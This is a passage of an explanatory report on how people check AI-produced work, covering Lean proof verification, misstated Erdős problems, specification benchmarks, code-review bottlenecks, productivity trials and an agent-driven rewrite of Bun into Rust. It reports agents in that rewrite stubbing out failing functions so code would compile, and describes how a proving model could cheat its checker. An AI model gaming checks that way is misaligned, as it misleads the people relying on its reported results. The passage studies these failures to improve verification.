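A line is generally worth including in a request if a competent agent with access to the same files would get something wrong without it. Examples include a rounding rule, a ban on opening a certain folder and a warning about slow tests. A description of the project's folders is usually unnecessary, as is a second explanation of something the request already makes clear.

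Implementation details help when the agent can't discover them, but they quickly go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specifications in active public projects contain such details, often function names or library versions. If a programmer later renames a function, the specification becomes wrong even though the program still does the same thing. It is more useful to include facts about an outside service that the agent can't access.

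Wording matters when it changes what the request requires. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that his team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. This is consistent with the finding that technical vocabulary rarely helped students, because replacing "should" with "must" changes the requirement itself. Numbers are useful for the same reason. One project in the study required tests to cover at least 80% of the code and gave the command for checking it, which leaves much less room for interpretation than "test the code well".

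If a prompt will run many times, its writer can also test which lines to remove. Yang and colleagues built a program that tried different combinations of requirements and measured how well the model met all of them, including those the program had left out of the prompt. The resulting prompts were 41 to 45% shorter and performed 3.8% better on average. A person can approximate this by deleting a line, rerunning the same examples and checking whether any results get worse.

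A requirement still applies after it is removed from the prompt, so Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to check every requirement, stated or not. If a model now rounds grocery bills correctly without being told to, a developer can delete the sentence about decimals but should keep the test that expects 15.44.

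## How can the result be checked, and against what?

Testing that one grocery bill totals 15.44 reveals little about any other bill. People can check a model's work in several stronger ways, but all of them miss some errors.

Suppose a restaurant asks a model to write a program that splits a bill. The program takes an amount and a number of people and returns a list of shares. The shares must add up to the bill, and no two may differ by more than a cent. The table lists five checks, roughly in order of how much they establish.

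| Check | What it establishes | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs | It produces some output for this input | A misspelled name that stops the program | Any wrong amount |
| Examples pass | The output is right for these inputs | $9.00 split three ways comes to $4.50 each | $10.00 split three ways comes to $3.33 each, if every example divides evenly |
| Properties hold on random inputs | The shares add up for thousands of random bills | The cent missing from the $10.00 bill | A mistake for groups of more than 20, if the random groups are all smaller |
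| A person reads the code | Someone who understands the task noticed nothing wrong | Code that also sends every bill to an outside server | A "<" that should be "≤" |
| A proof checker accepts a proof | The program meets the specification for every valid input | The mistake for large groups | One person pays the whole bill, if the specification only requires the shares to add up |

The second check covers only particular values, but *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified programs, points out that the last covers all valid inputs. Reading is hard to place in the order because random tests are better at finding a lost cent, but a reader can object to something that nobody thought to specify.

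Readers can miss errors that a proof checker catches. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof drafted by ChatGPT that wrongly assumed a function never gave the same output for two different inputs. The human authors overlooked the error. They then used Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, to write the proof in Lean. They noticed that the original function didn't work only after Lean had accepted the result. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. The Lean check therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not that the draft's argument was sound.

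Experts' published work can contain such gaps too. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, report that when the mathematician Terence Tao used Lean to check an argument from one of his papers, he found a step he hadn't justified.

A proof checker also needs protection against a model that cheats. The model could make the theorem trivial by redefining a word in it, use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or switch off part of the checking. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator requires the theorem and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy. It then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it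 runs in. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely has bugs, but that they should let a false proof through extremely rarely.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Comparator doesn't check whether the trusted copy states what mathematicians meant. Checking the proof is called verification, and checking that the statement has the intended meaning is called validation. Several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős show that a proof can pass verification even when its statement fails validation.

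In November 2025, Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder version appears in a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős published in two collections of problems in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question. The proof had no mistake in it, so readers could find the mismatch only by comparing the formal statement with the 1996 paper.

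The formal statement of Problem 124 also contained an unintended assumption. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection of problems stated in Lean, the assumption did no harm because Aristotle's proof never used it.

Problem 728 was trivial as first stated. Write *a*! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *a*. The problem asks how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be if

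a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

In the first formal version, the question was whether, for any positive numbers ε and *C*, this can happen with *a* and *b* both greater than ε*n* and a gap greater than *C* log *n*. If ε is less than 1, one can set *a* and *b* equal to *n*. The condition is then that *n*! × *n*! divides itself, and the gap is *n*, which exceeds *C* log *n* once *n* is large enough.

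Here the formal version matched its source, but the source was wrong. Tao wrote that Erdős had formulated the problem incorrectly, and that a version in the intended spirit had existed for only a few months. The unwanted solutions reveal the mistake. The repaired version limits *a* and *b* to at most (1 − ε)*n*, which rules out *a* = *b* = *n*, and requires the gap to lie between two fixed multiples of log *n*. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved it. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own, although people first had to work out what the question should have been.

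In other cases the wording can be translated into several statements, none of them mistaken, and the answer depends on which one is used. Problem 741 involves the "density" of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers up to *N* that belong to it as *N* grows. For some sets this share never settles down, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density, the share's highest and lowest long-run values. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remains open.

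### How people find misstated problems

Google DeepMind's collection contains 7,559 formal statements, 1,642 of them open problems. Contributors have corrected 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. In 252 cases, the source was accurate, but the person or model writing the Lean version changed the meaning. In 23, the source left out something that experts take for granted, for example that a claim applies only to large numbers. In the other 16, the source was wrong.

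Many translation errors come from details of Lean that a mathematician wouldn't think about. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. The polynomial *x*² + 3*x* + 1 should qualify, since its coefficients are 1, 3 and 1. But in Lean it also has a coefficient of zero for *x*³, *x*⁴ and every higher power. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

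A small test of the definition would have revealed this immediately. The project now encourages contributors to prove such tests whenever they define something new, and the collection contains 2,144 of them. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each contribution, increasingly using language models to compare it with the source.

The project also runs automated provers on the whole collection, trying to prove and disprove each statement. When a prover settles an open problem, it is usually because someone misstated the problem. This is how contributors discovered a mistake in Problem 918, which is about coloring the points of an infinite graph so that no two linked points share a color. A draft required certain parts of the graph to need exactly countably infinitely many colors, instead of at most that many. A part with no links fails this requirement because it needs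 only one color. Commenters on Bloom's website found trivial solutions to one reading of the problem, and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found them for another. Erdős had written "at most" in a 1968 paper and left it out in 1969.

Provers find mistakes in teaching material in the same way. *Aristotle* (2025) describes running the prover on a few chapters of Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis. Four exercises turned out to be false as written, and the prover produced a counterexample to each.

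These methods still miss some errors. An audit checked 100 statements of solved problems and supporting results from the first tagged release of Google DeepMind's collection, and found that 14 didn't match their sources. Seven had slightly different meanings but were no easier to prove, and four were impossible to prove. The three that weakened the original claim are the most dangerous, because a proof of the weaker claim looks like a proof of the original.

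One way to reduce the risk is to choose problems that are easy to state. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly involve simple operations on whole numbers and don't depend on long chains of definitions. Another way is to have a person write the statement. For Problem 367, as dwohnitmok recounts in *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, the mathematician Boris Alexeev had Aristotle formalize a disproof but wrote the final statement himself in case the AI exploited a loophole. Dividing the work this way is reasonable in other fields too, since a statement is often a few lines long and its proof may run to thousands.

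### When the same model writes the check

Suppose the restaurant asks for "10% off bills over $50". A model could take this to mean 10% off the part above $50, and charge $77 for an $80 bill. If the owner meant 10% off the whole bill, the right price is $72. If the same model wrote the test, it would probably use $77 as the correct answer, and the program would pass. A second model might not help, because it could misread the wording in the same way. An owner who writes down that an $80 bill should come to $72, and checks the program against that, would catch the mistake without reading any code.

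Shared misreadings are easier to study in formal specifications than in ordinary tests, because a proof can show whether two specifications mean the same thing. *CLEVER* (2025) uses such proofs in a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks described in English. For each task, the model must write a formal specification in Lean and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) supplies the specification and requires only the code and proof, so it can't show whether a model would have misread the request.

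Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on every CLEVER task and concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written hidden specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's makers reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. In 48 cases the problem was a pitfall of Lean's notation. A common one was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might say that the list is not empty and the result is its largest number, which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Most of the other mistakes were misreadings of the English.

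Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of these flaws. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the flawed specifications and proved that the programs met them, GPT-5.4 did so for 33, and Kimi for 24. Attempting a proof is most likely to reveal a bad specification when the mistake makes the specification impossible to satisfy. A mistake that makes the specification too weak makes the proof easier.

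Comparing two separately written specifications worked much better. But on five of the 81 tasks with a flawed specification or supporting definition, an agent still proved its specification equivalent to the hidden one, which a person had written. In some of these cases the model had repeated the person's mistake, and in others both specifications relied on the same faulty definition. In the rest, the two were equivalent only because no program could satisfy either. Five out of 81 is encouraging, but two specifications by the same model would probably share more mistakes than one by a model and one by a person.

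Under CLEVER's rules, Claude succeeded on at most 59 tasks, while the best system in the original 2025 tests succeeded on one. When Sosso and colleagues let Claude prove its programs against its own specifications, it succeeded on 151. Much of the increase from 59 to 151 comes from the faulty hidden specifications and from 13 tasks whose descriptions have more than one defensible reading. However, for the higher figure, Claude itself judged whether each specification was a fair reading of the task. The researchers inspected these judgments and found them reliable, but CLEVER's makers confirmed only that the hidden specifications were wrong, not that Claude's were right.

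*VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, tests a specification on sample outputs when it can't prove whether the specification is correct. For $10.00 split three ways, a good postcondition should accept shares of $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33, but reject three shares of $3.33 or a split of $10.00, $0 and $0. The restaurant's owner could supply these cases without knowing any Lean, and the $10.00, $0 and $0 split would expose a specification that only requires the shares to add up. A few cases won't catch every error, though. Sosso and colleagues cite earlier work that tested CLEVER's specifications automatically and flagged only 18 tasks.

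### Leaving the deductions to a solver

A model can also translate a problem into formulas and leave all the reasoning to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying the formulas or shows that there are none.

In one puzzle, Ana, Ben and Chloe each give a talk on a different day, Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Ana speaks the day before Ben. Ana speaks on Tuesday only if Chloe speaks on Wednesday. The task is to work out who speaks on which day.

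1. The model numbers the days from 1 to 3 and writes *a*, *b* and *c* for the days on which Ana, Ben and Chloe speak.
2. It translates the clues into three formulas: *a*, *b* and *c* are all different; *b* = *a* + 1; and if *a* = 2, then *c* = 3.
3. The solver looks for values that fit. By the second formula, Ana and Ben speak on Monday and Tuesday or on Tuesday and Wednesday. The latter would leave only Monday for Chloe, but the third formula would require her to speak on Wednesday. So Ana speaks on Monday, Ben on Tuesday and Chloe on Wednesday.
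4. Ordinary software adds a formula that excludes this answer and runs the solver again. The solver finds nothing else, so the answer is unique.

The deductions are now as reliable as the solver, and the remaining risk is in step 2. Suppose the model reverses the last clue and writes "if *c* = 3, then *a* = 2". The solver then deduces correctly from the wrong constraint and gives a wrong answer, with Chloe on Monday, Ana on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday. The second run confirms that this is the only solution to the constraints as written.

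The person can catch this by checking the answer against the original puzzle, where Ana may speak on Tuesday only if Chloe speaks on Wednesday. Some translation errors are even easier to notice because they produce too many solutions. If the model leaves out the rule that the talks are on different days, the solver finds four solutions to a puzzle that should have one. Errors are hardest to catch when the solver reports that there is no solution, because the person has no answer to compare with the clues. Someone then has to check the formulas instead.

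When the original problem is already a program, nobody has to translate from English. In 2024, Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues, in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, presented LLMLift, which rewrites ordinary code for specialized tools. One of their examples is a C++ program that blends two images by going through them pixel by pixel, adding the two values and subtracting 255. LLMLift handles it as follows:

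1. The model receives the C++ code and a list of permitted operations, each defined in Python. It rewrites the program as one expression that adds the two grids of numbers and subtracts 255 from every entry.
2. The model writes a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the original program goes around its loop. In this case it would say that the rows finished so far match the new expression.
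3. A theorem prover uses the invariant to check that the two programs give the same result for every input.
4. Fixed rules convert the expression into NumPy, a Python library for working with grids of numbers. The result is `a + b - 255`.

The model does more here than in the puzzle because it also has to generate the invariant. A bad invariant makes the proof fail, but it can't make a wrong translation pass. Bhatia and colleagues report that LLMLift translated seven more test programs than earlier tools and was six times faster on average.

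Even so, the proof covers only the human-written Python definitions of the operations, which use integers of any size. Image files often store each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and NumPy arrays can do the same. Two pixels of value 100 should give 100 + 100 − 255 = −55, but in such an array NumPy wraps this around to 201, so a pixel that should be black comes out bright. Someone who knows how the images are stored could prevent this by choosing a larger number type.

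### When is checking cheaper than producing?

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching. Once someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer. But if someone says that 8,053 has no such factors, the person checking has to repeat the search or ask for a proof, because there are no factors to multiply.

The same asymmetry affects benchmarks of unsolved mathematics. Some use only problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which doesn't fit this format. If the object sought doesn't exist, no submission can pass, and the makers of one such benchmark estimate that this is true of 10 to 40% of its problems. The checking programs can also be wrong. In July 2026 the benchmark's makers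 dropped two problems because their checkers didn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

Checking proofs written in ordinary language takes a lot of expert work. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. Much of this work can go into useless solutions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a project in which experts graded 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems and judged 13 (6.5%) to be meaningfully correct.

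Lean checks proofs automatically, but somebody has to write the proof in Lean first. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took up 18 pages. According to Epoch AI, the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Agents are making this work easier. *LeanMarathon* describes a system that formalized all seven main theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The system received the seven target statements in a separate file, so it didn't have to decide what to prove.

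Writing a good formal statement also takes work, but people can reuse it. Google DeepMind's collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture when a counterexample appeared in July 2026, and a formal proof against that statement confirmed the result. The statement also predated the solution, so nobody could have fitted it to the answer.

Outside mathematics, the effort needed to check a result depends mostly on whether checking a small part of it is enough. The restaurant's owner can add up three shares in a few seconds, and the manager in the first section could learn a lot from checking twenty accounts. A summary of a 200-page contract is harder to check. A reader can quickly look up each clause the summary mentions, but has to read the whole contract to find out whether the summary left out an important one.

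## Do errors now arrive faster than people can catch them?

Most checks take somebody's time, and a team with coding agents can have far more code to check than it used to. Some made-up numbers show how more errors can then reach users even if each change is less likely to contain one.

Suppose a team makes ten changes a day to its software, and 10% of them contain a fault. Reviewers read all ten and catch 80% of the faults. That leaves 0.2 faults a day, so about one a week reaches users.

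The team then starts using an agent and makes fifty changes a day. Only 5% of these are faulty, half the old rate, but that is still 2.5 faults a day. The reviewers have time to read twenty changes, which contain an average of one fault, and they miss 0.2 faults a day. If the other thirty changes ship unread, another 1.5 faults ship with them, for a total of 1.7 a day, or more than eight a week.

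More generally, suppose a team makes *N* changes a day and a share *p* of them is faulty. If reviewers read *R* changes and catch a share *c* of the faults in them, the number that escape each day is

p × (N − c × R).

With the agent, the part in brackets is 34, so to get back to one escaped fault a week, the team would need the share of faulty changes to fall to about 0.6%. Closer reading would help only a little, because even perfect reviewers would miss the 1.5 faults in the changes they never saw. Skimming all fifty changes in the same time would help only if the reviewers still caught more than 32% of the faults.

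The team can also change what it does with unread work.

| Policy | Changes shipped per day | Faults reaching users per day |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, everything read | 10 | 0.2 |
| Agent, unread changes shipped | 50 | 1.7 |
| Agent, unread changes held back | 20 | 0.2 |
| Agent, riskiest twenty read, the rest shipped | 50 | 0.9 |

Holding back unread changes keeps the number of escaped faults the same and still doubles the team's output. But the queue grows by thirty changes a day, and after a five-day week the reviewers are seven and a half days behind, so the team might as well have the agent write less. The last row assumes that reviewers can pick out risky changes well enough that the twenty they read each day contain two of that day's 2.5 faults.

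Whether errors now arrive faster than real teams can catch them depends on how much more code the teams produce, how good it is and how much of it they check.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured how open-source projects changed after their developers adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Some Cursor users save a configuration file in the project's repository, so the researchers could date each adoption by when that file first appeared. They found 806 projects with this file, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that showed no sign of Cursor but had similar activity and numbers of contributors before the adoptions.

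The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over time. If both groups became busier because open-source work in general picked up, that shared increase cancels out, and the researchers attribute the remaining difference to Cursor.

In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis software, which looks for suspicious code without running it, rose by 30% and stayed up. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 41% and also stayed up. A second statistical model linked these increases to slower work later.

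A warning isn't necessarily an error, and a project that grows quickly will collect more warnings even if its code is no worse. The rise in complexity is harder to dismiss, because it remained after the researchers accounted for how fast the projects were growing. The results also depend on the assumption that the adopters would have developed like the other projects without Cursor. That assumption would be wrong if many teams adopted Cursor just as they were starting something large.

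Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, so many may have had nobody to review the agent's work. The agents were also early versions. Cursor introduced its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025, although the main results were the same for projects that adopted before and after those dates. The study is good evidence that a burst of code can leave a lasting burden, but it doesn't count the faults that reached users or show how large the burden would be with current models.

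### Has the code become more secure?

The made-up team's agent halved the share of faulty changes, but models may not have improved that much on security flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year, and the share of their code that passed its security tests stayed at 56%.

If the share of faulty changes stayed at 10% in the example, 3.4 faults a day would go uncaught instead of 1.7. A model can get much better at writing programs that work without getting better at writing secure ones, because a program that stores passwords insecurely still lets people log in. Users will report a broken login page within minutes, but they may never notice how the program stores their passwords.

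Veracode's pass rate depends on which tasks the company chose, and most changes to a program have little to do with security, so the result doesn't mean that 44% of everyday changes contain a security flaw. The rate also measures what models produce before anyone checks it. According to He and colleagues, earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether people write more or less secure code with a model's help.

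### How much code goes unchecked?

Most of the figures on unchecked code come from companies that sell ways to check it. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and found that 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's history. The 96% figure isn't very informative, since few developers would fully trust a colleague's code either. The 48% figure is more worrying, although the other 52% may check most of the time.

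ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* reports that 60% of organizations in a 2026 survey by the testing company Tricentis had shipped untested code. The figure was slightly higher in 2025, at 63%, although the article blames the growing use of AI. The explanations did change, with 40% citing accidental lapses in quality control in 2025 and 32% admitting in 2026 that they had done it knowingly.

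Surveys differ on how many organizations use AI-generated code in production. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI-generated code is in production at 44.7% of firms*, describes a survey of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners on five continents for the company Flux. The same month, Sauce Labs (2026), which sells software testing, reported from a survey of 400 American executives and engineering leaders that AI had generated more than a tenth of the production code at 83% of organizations. By November, Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, had reported on a study that found verification "has not kept pace with that shift". The headline figures show how common AI-generated code is, but a team counted in them may have checked every line before shipping it.

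Some organizations do hold code back. In the Flux survey, another 35% used AI to write code but kept it out of their products because they couldn't see clearly enough what it changed. Albee (2026), writing for Sauce Labs, cites a working paper on more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI tools raised code output by 741% and software releases by only 20%. Code waiting for review may explain part of the difference, but so may larger releases and discarded code.

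*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes the most useful of these surveys, in which the publication LeadDev asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders what reviewers do. Half said each developer now opened at least 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody can review before they become part of the program. Two-thirds said pull requests had also grown larger.

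In that survey, 82% said that developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand, so unread code isn't the main problem in most of these organizations. But 58% said that reviewers understood what the code was for without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. In the formula, *R* has kept up with *N* better than one might fear, but *c* may have fallen. Picking out the risky changes will also be hard, since 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

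In the LeadDev survey, which was sponsored by the AI code review company CodeRabbit, 45% of respondents named review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A survey for Undo, a debugging company, found that the bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Sauce Labs, a testing company, thinks the bottleneck is testing. All three could be right, but it is suspicious that each found the bottleneck where the company behind the claim had something to sell. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's DORA research program, gives some support to the general idea that checking code is the bottleneck. Engineers reported both faster work and extra verification work in all ten of the uses of AI it covers.

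### Are more errors getting through?

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that four in five organizations in one study had experienced outages caused by AI-generated code. That figure counts an organization with one outage the same as one with fifty. Code written by people causes outages too, so the figure can't show whether outages have become more common.

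Records of what teams did are better evidence. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output.

More bugs per developer are to be expected if developers produce more code of the same quality. The rise in incidents per pull request is more telling, because a larger number of pull requests can't explain it. In the made-up example, escaped faults also rise from 0.02 to 0.034 per change, even though the code is better, because more of it goes unread. But if pull requests have also become larger, as the LeadDev respondents say, each one contains more code that could fail. The Faros data therefore suggest that more errors are getting through,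 but don't show whether reviewers are catching a smaller share of them. Unlike the Cursor study, the data also lack a comparison group.

### Does AI save time once people have checked its work?

Surveys can also mislead because developers can be wrong about how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, showed this in a randomized trial for the research organization METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

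The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

This is a reason to be careful with results such as those from Black Duck's March 2026 survey of 831 software professionals. In that survey, AI saved developers an average of eight hours a week, and 92% of teams reported productivity gains. But the trial doesn't show that current tools slow people down, because it used tools from the first half of 2025, and its developers had less to gain from help because they knew their projects unusually well.

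METR (2026) tried to update the result with newer tools, in a study that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The estimate for the 47 new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

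METR considers these figures a poor guide to the real effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty, because they might be randomly assigned to the group without AI. The study therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

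METR thinks AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analyst tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, deliberately choosing assumptions that favored a high figure. No correction can recover the results of tasks that developers never submitted.

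Neither trial shows how many errors went uncaught. Some developers in the second trial told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. A fair comparison of speed would have to account for this.

### Rewriting half a million lines in eleven days

The evidence so far suggests that checking limits what teams gain from agents. But in May 2026 one engineer used agents to produce more than a million lines of code in eleven days, and the result now runs on a very large number of computers. Sumner (2026) describes how he did it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many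 of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that would lead to such mistakes.

Sumner is Bun's creator and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. He estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers a year by hand. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The work went as follows:

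1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for translating the code. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them himself.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.
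4. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
5. The agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the code until every test passed on every platform.

Sumner didn't have to write down what Bun should do, because the old program already determined that. He told the agents to copy its behavior and structure as closely as possible, and they could look up any detail in the Zig code. The tests, which provided a separate check, were in TypeScript, so they could run against either version without changes. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

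The agents still exploited gaps in their instructions. When Sumner told them to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compile without errors. He noticed and changed the instructions for the whole process instead of fixing the functions one by one.

He read a lot of the new code next to the Zig original, though not all of it, and checked that the reviewing agents were finding real discrepancies. Most of the rewrite would count as unreviewed if only human reading counted, but the compiler, the tests and two reviewing agents had covered the parts he didn't read.

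By July 8, eight weeks after the new code replaced the old, Bun's developers knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced and had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the instruction inside it, whereas Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that instruction out of the version that users receive. One omitted instruction updated a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development, so some pages stopped refreshing properly. Another fault lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached that limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

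There may be more faults that nobody had found by then, and Sumner had an obvious interest in his employer's model succeeding. But the new version was in real use. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, along with the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner writes that barely anyone noticed the change, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux.

Bun's rewrite shows that if other checks cover all the code, agents can write it far faster than people can read it without introducing a large number of errors. It is much weaker evidence about new features, because Bun already had tests that had accumulated over years. A team that asks an agent for its first booking page has no old page to copy and no tests that describe the new one. Somebody has to write those tests or read the code, and either job can take longer than the agent needs to write the page.

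### Can models review each other's code?

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. If this works, the number of changes a team can check no longer depends on how many people it has. But the review adds little if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer.

At Bun, the reviewing agents were also Claude, but they worked separately from the agents that wrote the code. They typically saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, then immediately freed memory the library still needed to finish closing it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewer noticed that the library would use the freed memory and then free it a second time.

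A reviewer can find this kind of mistake without knowing what the user wants, because the rules of the language and library determine what is correct. A reviewer may miss a misunderstood request, because a second model can misread it the same way the first did, as with the restaurant's discount in the previous section.

Suppose half of the made-up team's 2.5 daily faults are slips in the code and half are misunderstandings of the request, and an automated reviewer reads all fifty changes before people read their twenty. If it catches 80% of both kinds, only about 0.3 faults a day reach users. If it catches 80% of the slips but none of the misunderstandings, because it misreads the request in the same way, 1.0 faults a day reach users. That is still clearly better than the 1.7 without an automated reviewer, but five out of six of the remaining faults are misunderstandings, so people would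 do best to spend their time checking whether each change does what the team wanted.

Reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the writer. Two agents reviewed every line of the initial Bun translation, yet the project still ended up with 19 known faults. Code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently may mislead the agent reviewing it as much as the agent writing it. Since all the agents were Claude, the project can't show whether another company's model would have caught more.

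Automated review also uses some of the time it saves. According to Kerner, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, so a tool that raises many false alarms leaves people with less time to read code. The head of CodeRabbit told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to go through a human reviewer until their record improves.

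That arrangement depends on a record of which defects got through. Without one, a team can't tell whether its automated reviewer is catching errors or approving them faster. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organizations track the defects that reach users, while 30% said theirs track how many tokens their AI tools use.

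## How do the results and habits of experts differ from those of novices?

In the last section's made-up example, reviewers caught 80% of the faults in the changes they read, but real reviewers vary. Someone who doesn't know what a correct result looks like can read a change slowly and still approve a wrong one. They may also leave the most important fact out of the request.

The largest study of how much such knowledge matters is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. No researcher read the transcripts. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each one and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, using three signals:

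- how precisely the user framed directions
- what the user asked Claude to verify
- whether the user tended to correct Claude, or Claude the user

The expertise rating applies to the task, so a senior engineer asking their first question about Rust is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, then notice that it mishandles a month-end case.

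The same model judged whether users had achieved their goals fully, partly or not at all. Anthropic counted a full success as "verified" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user saying it worked. The analysis left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
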